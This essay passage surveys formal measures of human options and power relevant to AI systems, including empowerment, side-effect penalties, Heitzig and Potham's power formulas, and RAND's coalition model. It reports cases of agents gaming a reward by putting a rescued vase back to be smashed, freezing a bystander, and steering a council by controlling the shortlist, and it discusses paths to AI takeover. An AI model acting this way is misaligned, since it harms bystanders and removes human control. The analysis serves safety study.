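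Empowerment takes the maximum over all ways of acting, so duplicate actions don't lower it. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent picked evenly among them, the result would almost always be the same, and the action would carry less than 0.1 bits of information. The agent's empowerment is 1 bit, which corresponds to two distinct choices, because it could use the one action with a different effect half the time.

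Maria's empowerment is 1 bit with either taxi service, even though only the direct service will reliably get her to the hospital if she needs it. The direct service lets her choose between two places, which gives 1 bit. With the shared service she could end up in any of four places, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty about where she will go. Picking a taxi removes 1 of those bits, which is her empowerment.

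The maximum is hard to find in a large environment, so researchers often use the information that an agent's actual behaviour carries instead. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses this "effective empowerment" to decide what an AI assistant should write for a person. If the next words are easy to predict, typing them would give the person little influence, so the assistant can type them. An unpredictable word doesn't necessarily give the person more influence, though, because it may make no difference to what follows.

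Other researchers measure the AI agent's influence instead of the person's. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) treats an agent's effective empowerment as a sign of its capability, and *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates an artificial agent's empowerment from records of past behaviour. A high score could mean that the agent had taken over decisions a person used to make. Applying these methods to people would raise the same problem as Illich's housing figures, because actual behaviour shows what people did, not what they could have done.

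### Measuring what an AI agent forecloses

Safety researchers have also tried to stop AI agents from destroying options by accident. A robot told to cross a room quickly may break a vase because its designers forgot to tell it not to. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed a penalty based on which states of the world the robot could still bring about. Each state has a reachability between 0 and 1, which is lower the longer the robot would take to get there. The penalty, called relative reachability, is the average loss of reachability over all states compared with a baseline. If the model has 100 states and an action lowers the reachability of 30 of them from 1 to 0, the penalty is 0.3. Earlier penalties depended only on whether the robot could restore one particular state, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases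 was no larger than for breaking one.

Some baselines made the robot behave oddly. When the robot compared everything with the starting state, it took a dish off the conveyor belt in a simulated sushi restaurant, because a customer eating the sushi would have been irreversible. When the baseline was a world in which the robot had never acted, it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

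In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) used goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises any change in how well the robot could pursue a set of extra goals. They generated these goals at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in one of their simulated tests. They also argued that empowerment is too sensitive to how actions are described to be a good measure of a robot's impact. Duplicate actions don't change empowerment, as the 100-action example shows, but dividing a move into more steps can. If a programmer splits each move in the maze into two half-moves, the agent gets only half as far in the same number of actions.

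Both penalties depend on what the robot can still do. A robot that locks Maria's front door and can unlock it again has hardly changed what it can do, so both penalties are small even though she is stuck inside. Heitzig and Potham (2026) make this criticism in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* and propose measuring people's capabilities instead.

### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham published a first version of their measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and derived it more fully from axioms in 2026. They define a goal as a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which Maria is at the library. Her capability for that goal, C, is the probability that she would attain it if she tried, reduced a little for each step of delay. With a delay factor of 0.99 per step, a 90 percent chance of arriving after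 three steps gives a capability of 0.9 × 0.99³ ≈ 0.87. The calculation covers every goal she might have, so the AI system doesn't need information about where she wants to go today.

Individual power combines these capabilities into one number:

I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + … )

The exponent ζ determines how much reliability matters, and Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2. The direct service then gives Maria log₂(1² + 1²) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit. With the shared service, she has a 50% chance of reaching whichever of the four places she wants, so her power is log₂(4 × 0.5²) = log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

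| Service | Empowerment | Power with ζ = 1 | Power with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital or library, as Maria asks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two shared taxis with two possible destinations each | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any of the four places, as she asks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hospital only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of the four places at random | 0 | 0 | −2 |

These figures leave out the delay and the 2026 version's requirement that every state fulfil at least one goal. Under that requirement, Maria always has the goal of being where she already is, so her power can't fall below zero. Including that goal would give the direct service log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits and the shared one log₂ 2 = 1 bit, which leaves their order unchanged.

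The table also shows that squaring gives someone who can go only to the hospital, and so has no choice, the same score as someone who can try for any of four places at even odds. Adding up Cote's grades of accessibility had a similar fault, and squaring makes it worse. Three options, each with a grade of 0.3, would score only 0.27 instead of 0.9.

### What each axiom contributes

Heitzig and Potham impose six conditions on capability. It may depend only on how likely different courses of events are. It is 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach, 1 when the person has already attained it, and less than 1 otherwise. In between, it depends only on the capabilities the person might have one step later and their probabilities, and it rises continuously with them. If two situations share a possible next step, that step doesn't affect which situation ranks higher. Many formulas meet these conditions,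 and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest, the discounted probability, for practical reasons.

The conditions on power leave only the exponent open, apart from the unit of measurement:

| Condition | What it requires | Effect on the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | It doesn't matter which goals the capabilities belong to | Every goal has equal weight |
| Monotonicity | More capability for any goal means more power, without jumps | Every attainable goal adds something |
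| Independence | A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect their order | Each goal makes a separate contribution to a sum |
| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal the person can't attain changes nothing | Such goals contribute zero |
| Reliability preference | Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | Contributions rise faster than capability |
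| Delay invariance | Reducing all capabilities by the same factor never changes the order | The contribution is C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| Additivity | Power over two unrelated matters adds up | The total is a logarithm |

Additivity is the easiest to check. If Maria can choose among four destinations and, separately, between two evening meals, she has eight combinations. Her power over both is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the sum of 2 bits for the destination and 1 bit for the meal.

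Three of these conditions resemble those behind the cardinality rule. Independence is nearly the same in both. Monotonicity corresponds to the extra-option axiom, and neutrality largely corresponds to the no-choice axiom, since two people who can each attain only one goal tie if they are equally sure of attaining it. When every capability is either 0 or 1, individual power is the logarithm of the number of attainable goals, so it ranks people as counting does. It therefore has the same problem as counting in the case of the traveller who can choose between two colours of car, unless whoever writes the list of goals treats both colours as one goal.

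The reliability preference is the condition I expect most people to question. Suppose Maria can reach the library and the market with a probability of 0.5 each. If the library's probability rises to 0.9 and the market's falls to 0.1, her power rises from −1 bit to −0.29. Someone who values variety, as Raz did, could reasonably say that she has lost more than she gained. The axioms also don't require the exponent ζ to be exactly 2. Heitzig and Potham's main reason for choosing 2 is symmetry. A person who decides among k outcomes scores log₂ k, and only ζ = 2 gives a score of −log₂ k when chance alone decides with equal odds. But that argument needs negative scores, which are impossible once being where one already is counts as a goal. An evaluator should therefore report results for several exponents.

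### Goal revelation and the chain of bounds

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, November 2026) shows how goal revelation connects individual power and empowerment. Goal revelation is how many bits someone watching a person could learn about which goal that person is pursuing. If Maria is equally likely to want any of the four places, an observer can learn at most 2 bits.

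Suppose every ride ends at one of the four places, and Maria gets where she wanted 90 percent of the time. An observer who guesses that she wanted to go where she went will be wrong 10 percent of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits the observer's remaining uncertainty to 0.63 bits on average, so the rides must reveal at least 2 − 0.63 = 1.37 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate this floor from individual power, and it rises as power rises. The full chain is:

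floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence exercised ≤ empowerment

The second step holds because Maria's goal can affect the world only through what she does. The third holds because empowerment is a maximum over the ways she could act, which include how she actually acts. The floor also requires the goals to be equally likely and no course of events to fulfil more than one of them.

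None of these steps works in reverse. In one of the paper's examples, a person has three steps in which to act and four goals, each of which is to enter a particular room. One robot blocks the doors but lets the person flip any of seven switches that nobody cares about. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are 8³ = 512 possible sequences, and empowerment is 9 bits. Another robot freezes the switches and opens the doors. The person can then enter one of four rooms at one of three times, or never, which makes 13 possibilities and 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore block the doors, even though the person could then attain none of the goals. Adding switches or steps can widen the gap in empowerment without limit.

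The second failure is that revelation doesn't reliably measure whether people get what they want. Suppose a service takes Maria to the hospital or the library, as she asks, 90 percent of the time and otherwise leaves her at home. Where she ends up reveals 0.9 bits about her goal. If someone swaps the destinations, so that asking for the hospital gets her to the library and the reverse, an observer who knows about the swap learns exactly as much as before, but her capability for each goal falls from 0.9 to 0. This assumes that she keeps making the same requests. A real passenger would soon learn to ask for the library when she needed the hospital, which would restore her capability to 0.9.

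Revelation can also be low when the person has lost nothing. Suppose Maria takes a taxi to the market, on some days for bread and on others for fish. An observer who sees only where the taxi stops can't tell the two goals apart, even though Maria attains both.

To test the measures in less contrived cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 situations, each giving a person eight actions that led to five outcomes with random probabilities. The chain held in every situation. Empowerment averaged 0.59 bits, revelation 0.50 and the floor 0.27. The researchers then compared which of the 50 situations in each simulated environment scored highest on each measure. The same situation came first for empowerment and revelation 58 percent of the time, and for revelation and the floor 42 percent. The disagreements were usually mild, since the situation with the highest floor was on average at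 the 96th percentile for revelation. But the simulations excluded both failures by design, because every outcome was a possible goal and no requests got crossed. People outside a simulation also have far more than eight actions, and agreement weakened as the number of actions and outcomes grew.

### A floor estimated from interaction logs

Capabilities are hard to observe, because they concern what would happen if a person pursued goals they may not have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive a second floor on goal revelation, which needs only two figures from a system's records and allows goals to overlap. P is the share of attempts in which people attain the goal they were pursuing. Q is the average share of all the listed goals that an attempt fulfils, whether or not anyone wanted them. The floor is:

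P log₂(P/Q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − Q))

This compares how often people succeed with how often they would by chance. If every ride ends at one of the four places, Q is 0.25.

| Rides that go where Maria wanted | Floor on revelation, in bits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.37 |
| 60% | 0.40 |
| 25% | 0.00 |
| 0% | 0.42 |

A service that never takes Maria where she wants to go scores slightly higher than one that takes her there 60 percent of the time, because always being wrong is also informative. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that comparing P with Q shows whether a system does better or worse than chance. Anyone who uses the floor should therefore publish the success rate next to it, and for many purposes the success rate alone would be more useful.

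Records can also mislead when people adapt. Suppose Maria wants to go to each of the four places equally often, and the service always works except that requests for her friend's house take her somewhere else. Her success rate is 75 percent and the floor is 0.79 bits. After a few months she stops asking for her friend's house. Her success rate rises to 100 percent, and an evaluator who kept using the same formula would report 2 bits, although the service has not improved. The error arises because the formula assumes that she still pursues all four goals equally often. Her individual power is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits both before and after, because it includes what would happen if she asked for her friend's house. To calculate it, the evaluator has to find out that the service does not take her there, perhaps by requesting a trip.

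Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system to raise the floor, because a system rewarded for its own measurement has an incentive to distort it. A taxi service, for example, could distort the measurement by making difficult destinations hard to request.

### The world model

Calculating individual power exactly requires a model that lists the possible states of the world and the probabilities of moving between them. The calculation then works backwards from the final states. This is feasible for a maze or a taxi service with four destinations, but not for a city, and Heitzig and Potham leave estimation in very large models to later work. They also warn of "wishful thinking" if an AI system relies on a convenient but inaccurate model. A dispatch system that wrongly assumes a taxi always arrives would calculate Maria's power as 2 bits however long she waits. An outside evaluator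 could detect this error by ordering a sample of trips.

The model also includes the AI system's expected behaviour, so individual power, like any measure based only on probabilities, leaves out the dependence that Pettit objects to. As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a chance that the system stops working or turns against people. Suppose it is unavailable for one trip in ten. If Maria has no other way to travel, her power over the four destinations falls from 2 bits to log₂(4 × 0.9²) = 1.70. If she can phone a driver instead, it stays at 2. Comparing these figures gives some idea of how much she relies on the system, but the result depends on a guessed failure rate.

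### The list of goals

The choice of goals can change which of two systems scores higher. Suppose one service takes Maria to the hospital or the library, and another takes her only to the market, where she can visit any stall she likes. If the market counts as a single goal, the first service scores 1 bit and the second 0. If the fruit, fish and bread stalls count as separate goals, the second scores log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals may come in many more variations than others. As one solution, they consider making every state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But the result then depends on how finely the model describes the world, and the second service would still score higher in a model that included the stalls.

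Neutrality gives every goal the same weight, so a town that closed its hospital and opened a second library would leave power unchanged. Heitzig and Potham mention that the sum could weight each goal by how likely people are to have it. That would reduce the weight of trivial goals, but it would also give little weight to emergencies, which are rare but matter a great deal. An evaluator could instead report separately how well people can achieve a few essential goals, such as getting the basic services that no resident should lose.

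Individual power has the advantage of covering goals that people don't currently have. The girl who came to think engineering was dull still has less power as long as no firm will hire her as an engineer. But individual power can't detect persuasion, such as the software's effect on the saver's attitude to risk.

### The model of human behaviour

Empowerment is calculated as if people could use every action perfectly. Individual power allows for mistakes, and this can change which interface scores better. Suppose Maria can ask for either of two places but presses the wrong button 10 percent of the time, and each step of delay reduces her capability by 1 percent. If the system acts on her first request, her capability for each goal is 0.89 and her power is 0.67 bits. If it asks her to confirm, and starts again whenever she doesn't, her capability rises to 0.96 and her power to 0.89 bits. Asking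 a third time would lower her power slightly, because the extra delay would outweigh the few mistakes it caught.

Mistakes also limit how many options are worth offering. In one common model of imperfect choice, a person is a fixed number of times more likely to take the action that serves their goal than any other single action. If that factor is about 7.4, Maria picks the right destination from a menu of 6 about 60 percent of the time and has 1.09 bits of power. With 24 destinations, her success rate falls to 24 percent and her power to 0.50 bits. Heitzig and Potham show that the best menu size is about (7.4 − 1)/(ζ − 1), or roughly 6 when ζ = 2.

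The resemblance to choice overload follows from the assumptions. If ζ were 1, her power would rise from 1.84 bits with 6 destinations to 2.54 with 24, and no menu would be too long. The jam and chocolate experiments can't show which exponent is right, because they did not record how often people failed to find what they were looking for. Without measurements of Maria's mistakes, a designer who cited the formula as evidence for short menus would be assuming the conclusion.

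The behaviour model may also serve a purpose other than accuracy. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham assume that people expect the AI system to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. This assumption gives a system that is trying to increase people's power a reason to make clear commitments, such as labelling its buttons properly, and they say it isn't meant to be realistic. It may be sensible for design, but an evaluator who assumed the same would underestimate the power of people who rightly trust the system. To assess a system already in use, the evaluator would do better to watch people try to reach assigned destinations and use their actual error rate.

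## What if one person's options depend on another's?

Whether Maria can get a taxi depends on how many other people want one. Suppose the rebuilt town has six taxis, and each can carry one passenger an hour. In an ordinary hour, five of the 30 non-drivers want to travel, and all five can. On the morning of a flood warning, all 30 want to leave at once, so each has a 20 percent chance of a ride in that hour. Someone who listed each non-driver's options separately would write "taxi" 30 times in both cases, although the town can provide only six rides an hour.

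Most measures of option sets assume that a person who picks an option gets a known outcome. Bervoets (2009), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting*, points out that this is true only when people act alone. When people interact, each option leads to a set of possible outcomes, and other people's choices determine which one occurs. Bervoets therefore ranks situations by how well a person can predict what will happen. The CardMin ranking counts the possible outcomes of the person's most predictable option, and the CardMax ranking counts those of the least predictable option. In both, a lower number is better. A prisoner with no choices can predict everything, so Bervoets treats predictability as only one part of freedom of choice.

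### Cohen's locked room

G. A. Cohen argued that workers may each be free to leave their class even though they can't all leave it. He illustrated this with ten people in a locked room that has one key. Any of them can use the key to leave, but the door will let only one person out, and then nobody inside can open it again. In his example, nobody leaves. Each person is free to go, but Cohen thought they were collectively unfree.

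In *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, the philosopher Andreas Schmidt compares this room with one that all ten people can leave, one after another. He asks how a measure of a society's freedom could rank the second room higher, as it surely should. Adding up everyone's options gives 20 for both rooms, because each person in either room can stay or leave.

Counting the results the group can bring about does distinguish the two rooms. In the second room, any combination of people could end up outside, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible results, or 10 bits. In Cohen's room, either nobody leaves or exactly one of the ten does, so there are 11 possible results, or about 3.46 bits. Ten people with 1 bit of choice each have 10 bits as a group only if no one's choice restricts anyone else's.

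Individual power, Heitzig and Potham's measure of how many goals a person could attain and how reliably, also differs between the rooms, because it averages over what other people might want. If each of the other nine is equally likely to want to stay or leave, and everyone who wants the key has an equal chance of getting it, a person who tries to leave succeeds about 20 percent of the time, and a person who tries to stay always succeeds. With the exponent of 2 that Heitzig and Potham favour, each person's power is log₂(1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.06 bits.

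| Measure | Cohen's room | Room that all ten can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Options, added up | 20 | 20 |
| Combined results the group can bring about | 11 | 1,024 |
| Each person's power, in bits | 0.06 | 1 |
| CardMin (inside or outside) | 1 | 1 |
| CardMax (inside or outside) | 2 | 1 |

The figure of 0.06 depends on the assumption that other people might want to leave. If an evaluator took Cohen's story literally and assumed that none of the other nine would ever touch the key, they would calculate 1 bit for both rooms.

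### Options that people cannot all use at once

One response is to count an option only if everybody could use it at the same time. Under this rule, nobody in Cohen's room would have the option of leaving. The philosopher John Gray objected that the rule would also wrongly class telephone users as unfree, because no exchange can connect all its subscribers at once.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer look instead at which combinations of actions are open to a person. Someone who moves from the second room to Cohen's can no longer leave without trapping the others, but gains the ability to leave and trap them. Kramer thinks the lost combination was worth more and that the person is therefore less free. Schmidt answers with a variant in which the other nine people are convicts who will serve only the sentences they deserve if someone leaves. The tenth person is innocent, must wait two hours before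 leaving, and will be locked in for life if anyone else leaves first. Kramer's explanation no longer applies, because leaving would do no wrong. Yet for two hours the innocent person's whole future depends on the other nine.

Schmidt concludes that the problem in both cases is domination, in Philip Pettit's sense of being subject to someone else's unchecked power. Any one prisoner can take away everyone else's freedom. Telephone subscribers could block a call only by acting together, and they have no way to organise that. This explanation also lets Schmidt keep measuring freedom person by person. Attributing freedom to groups instead would require somebody to decide which groups count, since a person may belong to a social class, a congregation and the set of people who share her surname.

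An evaluator can handle most of this with the two grades that Cote gives each option, accessibility and robustness. The telephone is highly accessible because calls seldom fail, but the key is not accessible if several people want it. If nobody else wants the key, it still gets a low grade for robustness, because a single change of mind would remove the option. The room is a poor model of social class, though, because, as Schmidt notes, a worker who starts a business doesn't usually trap all the others. Carter gives a better explanation of why workers are less free, which is that moving up takes years of hard work and austerity, and these rule out many other things they might have done in that time.

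### Aggregating power across people

Even where people's options don't conflict, adding them up can hide some people's losses. When the town was rebuilt for cars, 70 drivers gained one option each and 30 non-drivers lost two each. The total rose by 70 − 60 = 10, so the average rose from 3.7 to 3.8. The result would have been the same if the non-drivers had been the people best able to bear the loss.

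Heitzig and Potham propose a different way to combine people's power, for use as an AI system's objective. If I₁, I₂ and so on are the individual powers of everyone affected, their aggregate power is:

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

The positive number ξ determines how much extra weight people with little power receive. When ξ = 1 and every option is fully reliable, each person's term is 1 divided by their number of options, so a person with one option adds 1 to the sum and a person with four adds 0.25. A bigger sum means less aggregate power. In the town, the rebuilding raises the sum from 70/4 + 30/3 = 27.5 to 70/5 + 30/1 = 44.

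| Treating the four types of car as separate options | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of options | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Average individual power, in bits | 1.88 | 1.63 |
| Aggregate power with ξ = 1 | −4.78 | −5.46 |
| Aggregate power with ξ = 2 | −2.95 | −5.04 |

The average in bits falls because a logarithm gives less weight to a fifth option than to a second. Aggregate power also falls, even though this way of describing cars favours the rebuilding most. No gain to the drivers could have prevented the fall in aggregate power. If each driver had a million vehicles to choose from, the drivers' terms would be close to zero, but the non-drivers' terms would still add up to 30, which is more than 27.5.

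That result follows from the conditions Heitzig and Potham impose. Several are familiar from the measurement of inequality. The total must not depend on which person has which amount of power, and it must rise when anyone gains power or when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one. Two others are less usual. Adding an all-powerful person must leave the total unchanged, so making a few people very powerful can raise it only up to a limit. And some losses to one person must be so serious that no gain to another, equally powerful person could make up for them.

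Heitzig and Potham apply this to a person who has two options and loses one, going from 1 bit to 0. If the only people who gain are 2^ξ − 1 or fewer others who also started with two options, no gain is large enough to outweigh the loss. With ξ = 1, one other person's gain can never outweigh it, and two others' gains can do so only if each goes from two options to more than four. With ξ = 3, at least eight others would have to gain.

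They concede that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it on the grounds that everyone has some minimal rights. But minimal rights are normally rights to particular things, whereas individual power gives every goal equal weight. The formula would therefore protect a resident's last remaining choice between a red taxi and a blue one as strongly as a choice between a violent home and the only alternative.

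The formula also gives odd results when the population changes. Everyone with finite power adds something to the sum, so every extra person lowers the aggregate. If all 30 non-drivers left the rebuilt town, the sum would drop from 44 to 14 and aggregate power would rise to −3.81, higher than before the rebuilding. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties of this kind in very large settings. An evaluator can avoid this problem by following the same people over time, including those who move away.

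### When an assistant helps one person at another's expense

Aggregation starts from how much power each person has, and Heitzig and Potham leave open how people affect one another's power. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) used simulated people to study the related question of what happens to a bystander when an AI assistant serves someone else.

Yang and colleagues used a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each try to reach a target square, score a point on arrival and then get a new target. The assistant learns by trial and error to help the user and has no instructions about the bystander. In one version, it tries to maximise the user's empowerment, measured here as how much information the user's moves carry about where the user will be three steps later. In the other, it infers the user's target and helps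 the user reach it. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been beside an assistant that moved at random, and generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Layouts where the bystander loses: assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Layouts where the bystander loses: assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes beside it | 43% | 49% |
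| Push or pull boxes beside it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Only the last two rows show a difference between the two objectives that is larger than chance would explain. Both objectives were tested in the same layouts, so cramped surroundings alone can't explain the bystander's losses in those rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's target treats the bystander as an obstacle, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. The other assistant has less reason to stop the bystander, because its calculation of the user's empowerment assumes that the bystander will move at random.

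In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's target, could not pull them back, and then stood on the target for the rest of the run. In another, a box penned the bystander into a corner from the start. The assistant could have moved the box but never did, because the user had nothing to gain from it. This counts as a loss for the bystander only because the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes free the bystander by luck. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander was no worse off.

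These percentages don't measure how often real assistants harm bystanders, because the program that drew up the layouts first placed boxes where they could trap the user, so that a helper always had something to do. Any drop in the bystander's empowerment, however small, also counts under the paper's definition. The estimate of empowerment fixes the bystander's first move and then has everyone, including the assistant, act at random, so it would only partly detect an assistant that waited to see where the bystander was going and then blocked the way. Cote's mind-reading enemy poses the same problem for Carter's measure. The experiment does show that an assistant can reduce a bystander's control without aiming to, and that making it more capable can either worsen or lessen the damage, depending on its objective.

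One remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts, in which people had to fetch a key before they could score. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had reduced the bystander's. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander scored more points and the user scored fewer.

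So the assistant's owner gives up some options for the bystander's gain, and may prefer a product that doesn't require this. A simple sum of the two people's options is also a weak safeguard for the bystander. Suppose the assistant can give the user 3 bits and the bystander none, or give each of them 1.4. The first choice has the higher sum, 3 against 2.8. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula with ξ = 1, the second scores higher, 0.40 against −0.17. Yang and colleagues tested only equal weights, and point out that there is no agreement on whose interests should come first. A hospital choosing a robot for its nurses might reasonably give patients more weight than the nurses would.

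### Options that people have only as a group

In Cohen's room an option disappears once somebody takes it, but other options last only if enough people take them. If the town's old tram needed 40 regular passengers to stay open, the 30 non-drivers could keep it only if ten drivers rode it too. If those ten switched to cars, the tram would close even though nobody had decided to close it. Each non-driver's list of options would have included the tram until that day, though none of them could have saved it.

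Heitzig and Potham mention that one could calculate the power of groups as well as individuals, by asking how reliably a group could attain its shared goals. But 100 adults can form about 10³⁰ different groups, which raises Schmidt's question of which groups to count. The question is easier when an organisation has rules about who may decide. For instance, a majority of the town council can bring back the tram, which no resident can do alone.

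Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, study decisions of this kind for RAND, an American policy research organisation. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if it can settle a decision whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and how many of their members are human.

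In a council of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens to them as the council gives seats to AI systems.

| Seats held by AI systems | Humans only | Mixed | AI systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, the three humans can still decide everything by themselves, but only if they all agree. With three AI members, the two remaining humans need at least one AI vote to pass anything. The number of human-only coalitions drops most when the first seat goes to an AI, from ten to four, and least when the third does, from one to zero, but that last drop ends the humans' ability to decide alone. For anyone tracking the number over time, whether it has reached zero therefore matters more than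 how fast it is falling.

The table also assumes that AI members vote independently. If both AI seats run the same model and always vote alike, they act as one member with two votes. The pair then needs only one human to join it to win, while the humans still need all three of their votes to win without it. If every vote is equally likely to go either way, each member of an all-human council casts the deciding vote 37.5 percent of the time. With the AI pair on the council, each human does so only 25 percent of the time, and the pair's joint vote decides 75 percent of the time. An evaluator who looked only at who held the seats would miss this difference.

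### Three ways to lose a say

Moon and Boudreaux think people could lose control of collective decisions in three ways. One is giving votes to AI systems, which they call AI enfranchisement. Another is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer humans take part. If the council shrinks from five humans to three, its minimal coalitions shrink from three members to two, and the number of these coalitions falls from ten to three. Two people can then decide for the whole town, but measuring the composition of coalitions would not detect this problem because every coalition is still entirely human.

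The remaining pathway is agenda control, which an AI system can use without having a seat. Suppose five human councillors must choose what to do with the old tram route, and an AI system picks the two options they vote on.

| Councillors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tram | Bus lane | Road |
| 2 | Bus lane | Road | Tram |
| 1 | Road | Tram | Bus lane |

The tram beats the bus lane by 3 votes to 2, the bus lane beats the road by 4 to 1, and the road beats the tram by 3 to 2. The system can therefore get any of the three results by choosing the right pair of finalists. All ten minimal coalitions consist of humans throughout. Preferences don't always form a circle like this, but a system that draws up the shortlist can always keep an option off it. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the subtlest of the three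 pathways, because people would not know about the alternatives the system had left out.

Moon and Boudreaux also define a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, and propose measuring how far a society is from it. Reaching this state does not reliably indicate that humans have lost control. A jury that must be unanimous has only one decisive coalition, all twelve jurors, yet every juror still has a say. A council of five independent AI systems that decides by majority vote has ten minimal coalitions, so it has not reached the terminal state, even though humans have no votes left. The condition describes concentrated power, and an evaluator has to look at who belongs to the decisive coalitions to find out whether humans have lost that power.

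The mathematics also doesn't show that the state is permanent. Boudreaux gives practical reasons to expect it to be: the AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing the systems would be costly. These reasons are stronger for some institutions than for others. AI systems that had been given all five seats on a town council could still lose them at the next election if state law let residents change the council's charter. The council's coalitions would be the same with or without that law, so the evaluator would also have to examine who can change the rules.

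Influence that stops short of a vote is harder to include. An AI system might write the briefing papers or recommend a decision ten minutes before the deadline, and five human councillors might approve whatever it suggested. One proposal in RAND's interview is to track how often people override a system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the system covers. A low override rate is ambiguous, because councillors would also rarely overrule a system that gave excellent advice. Boudreaux's habit of setting out ideas before asking an AI model anything suggests a way to tell the difference. If the councillors wrote down their preferred plans before seeing the recommendation, the town could check how often they changed their minds and whether the system's shortlist had left out a plan that several of them wanted.

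## Does AI lock people in, and how would anyone know?

Suppose that for twenty years a town's councillors have approved every plan their AI system recommended. Some observers would say the system had locked them in. Others would first ask whether the councillors could have rejected a plan, and whether they still could. Writers on AI use "lock-in" in both ways, so they could agree on every fact about the town and still disagree about whether it was locked in.

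### Lasting a long time and being hard to leave

The broadest definitions treat lock-in as predictable stability. Lukas Finnveden, who wrote *AGI and Lock-In* with Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, applies the term to any property of the world that will very probably hold for a very long time. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) A researcher can measure lock-in in this sense by choosing a feature of the world, setting error bounds, and checking whether the feature stays within them over a long period.

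Whether something counts as locked in depends heavily on the choice of bounds. Suppose attendance at a town's weekly market has stayed between 300 and 500 for two centuries. It is locked in if the bounds are 250 and 550, but not if they are 380 and 420.

Even with sensible bounds, this definition is too broad for studying options, since a practice may last only because people keep choosing it. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson makes a related complaint about the philosopher William MacAskill, who worries that the values governing people's actions will one day stop changing. Hanson points out that this could happen because a permanent ruler prevents all deviation, or for the very different reason that competition without any ruler keeps selecting the same values. The market could last for similar reasons, or because residents like it.

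| Why the market lasts | Could a resident shop elsewhere? |
|---|---|
| Residents prefer it | Yes |
| The council bans other shops | Not unless the council lifts the ban |
| Competition has closed every other shop | Not unless somebody opens a new one |

Attendance records would look the same in all three cases, but only the last two are lock-in in the stricter sense, in which a state persists because the alternatives have become inaccessible or very difficult to adopt. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this sense by defining lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. The stricter definition also covers cases that a test of stability would miss, such as the council's road, which locked the town in on the day it opened, long before anyone could have called the situation stable.

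Measuring people's options, as well as their choices, requires testing what happens when they try something else. Suppose an AI system starts writing residents' letters to the council, and the share who write their own falls from 60 percent to 10. The council then asks a random sample of residents to write a letter unaided. If 90 percent can do it, the same share as before the system arrived, residents have the same options but are choosing differently. If only 40 percent can, writing a letter without AI has become less accessible. The council needs the earlier figure because, without it, a result of 40 percent might mean that only 40 percent could ever write a letter unaided.

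Few studies of AI have run this kind of test. Most record what people or AI systems did, which can show that choices have become less varied but not that people have lost the alternatives.

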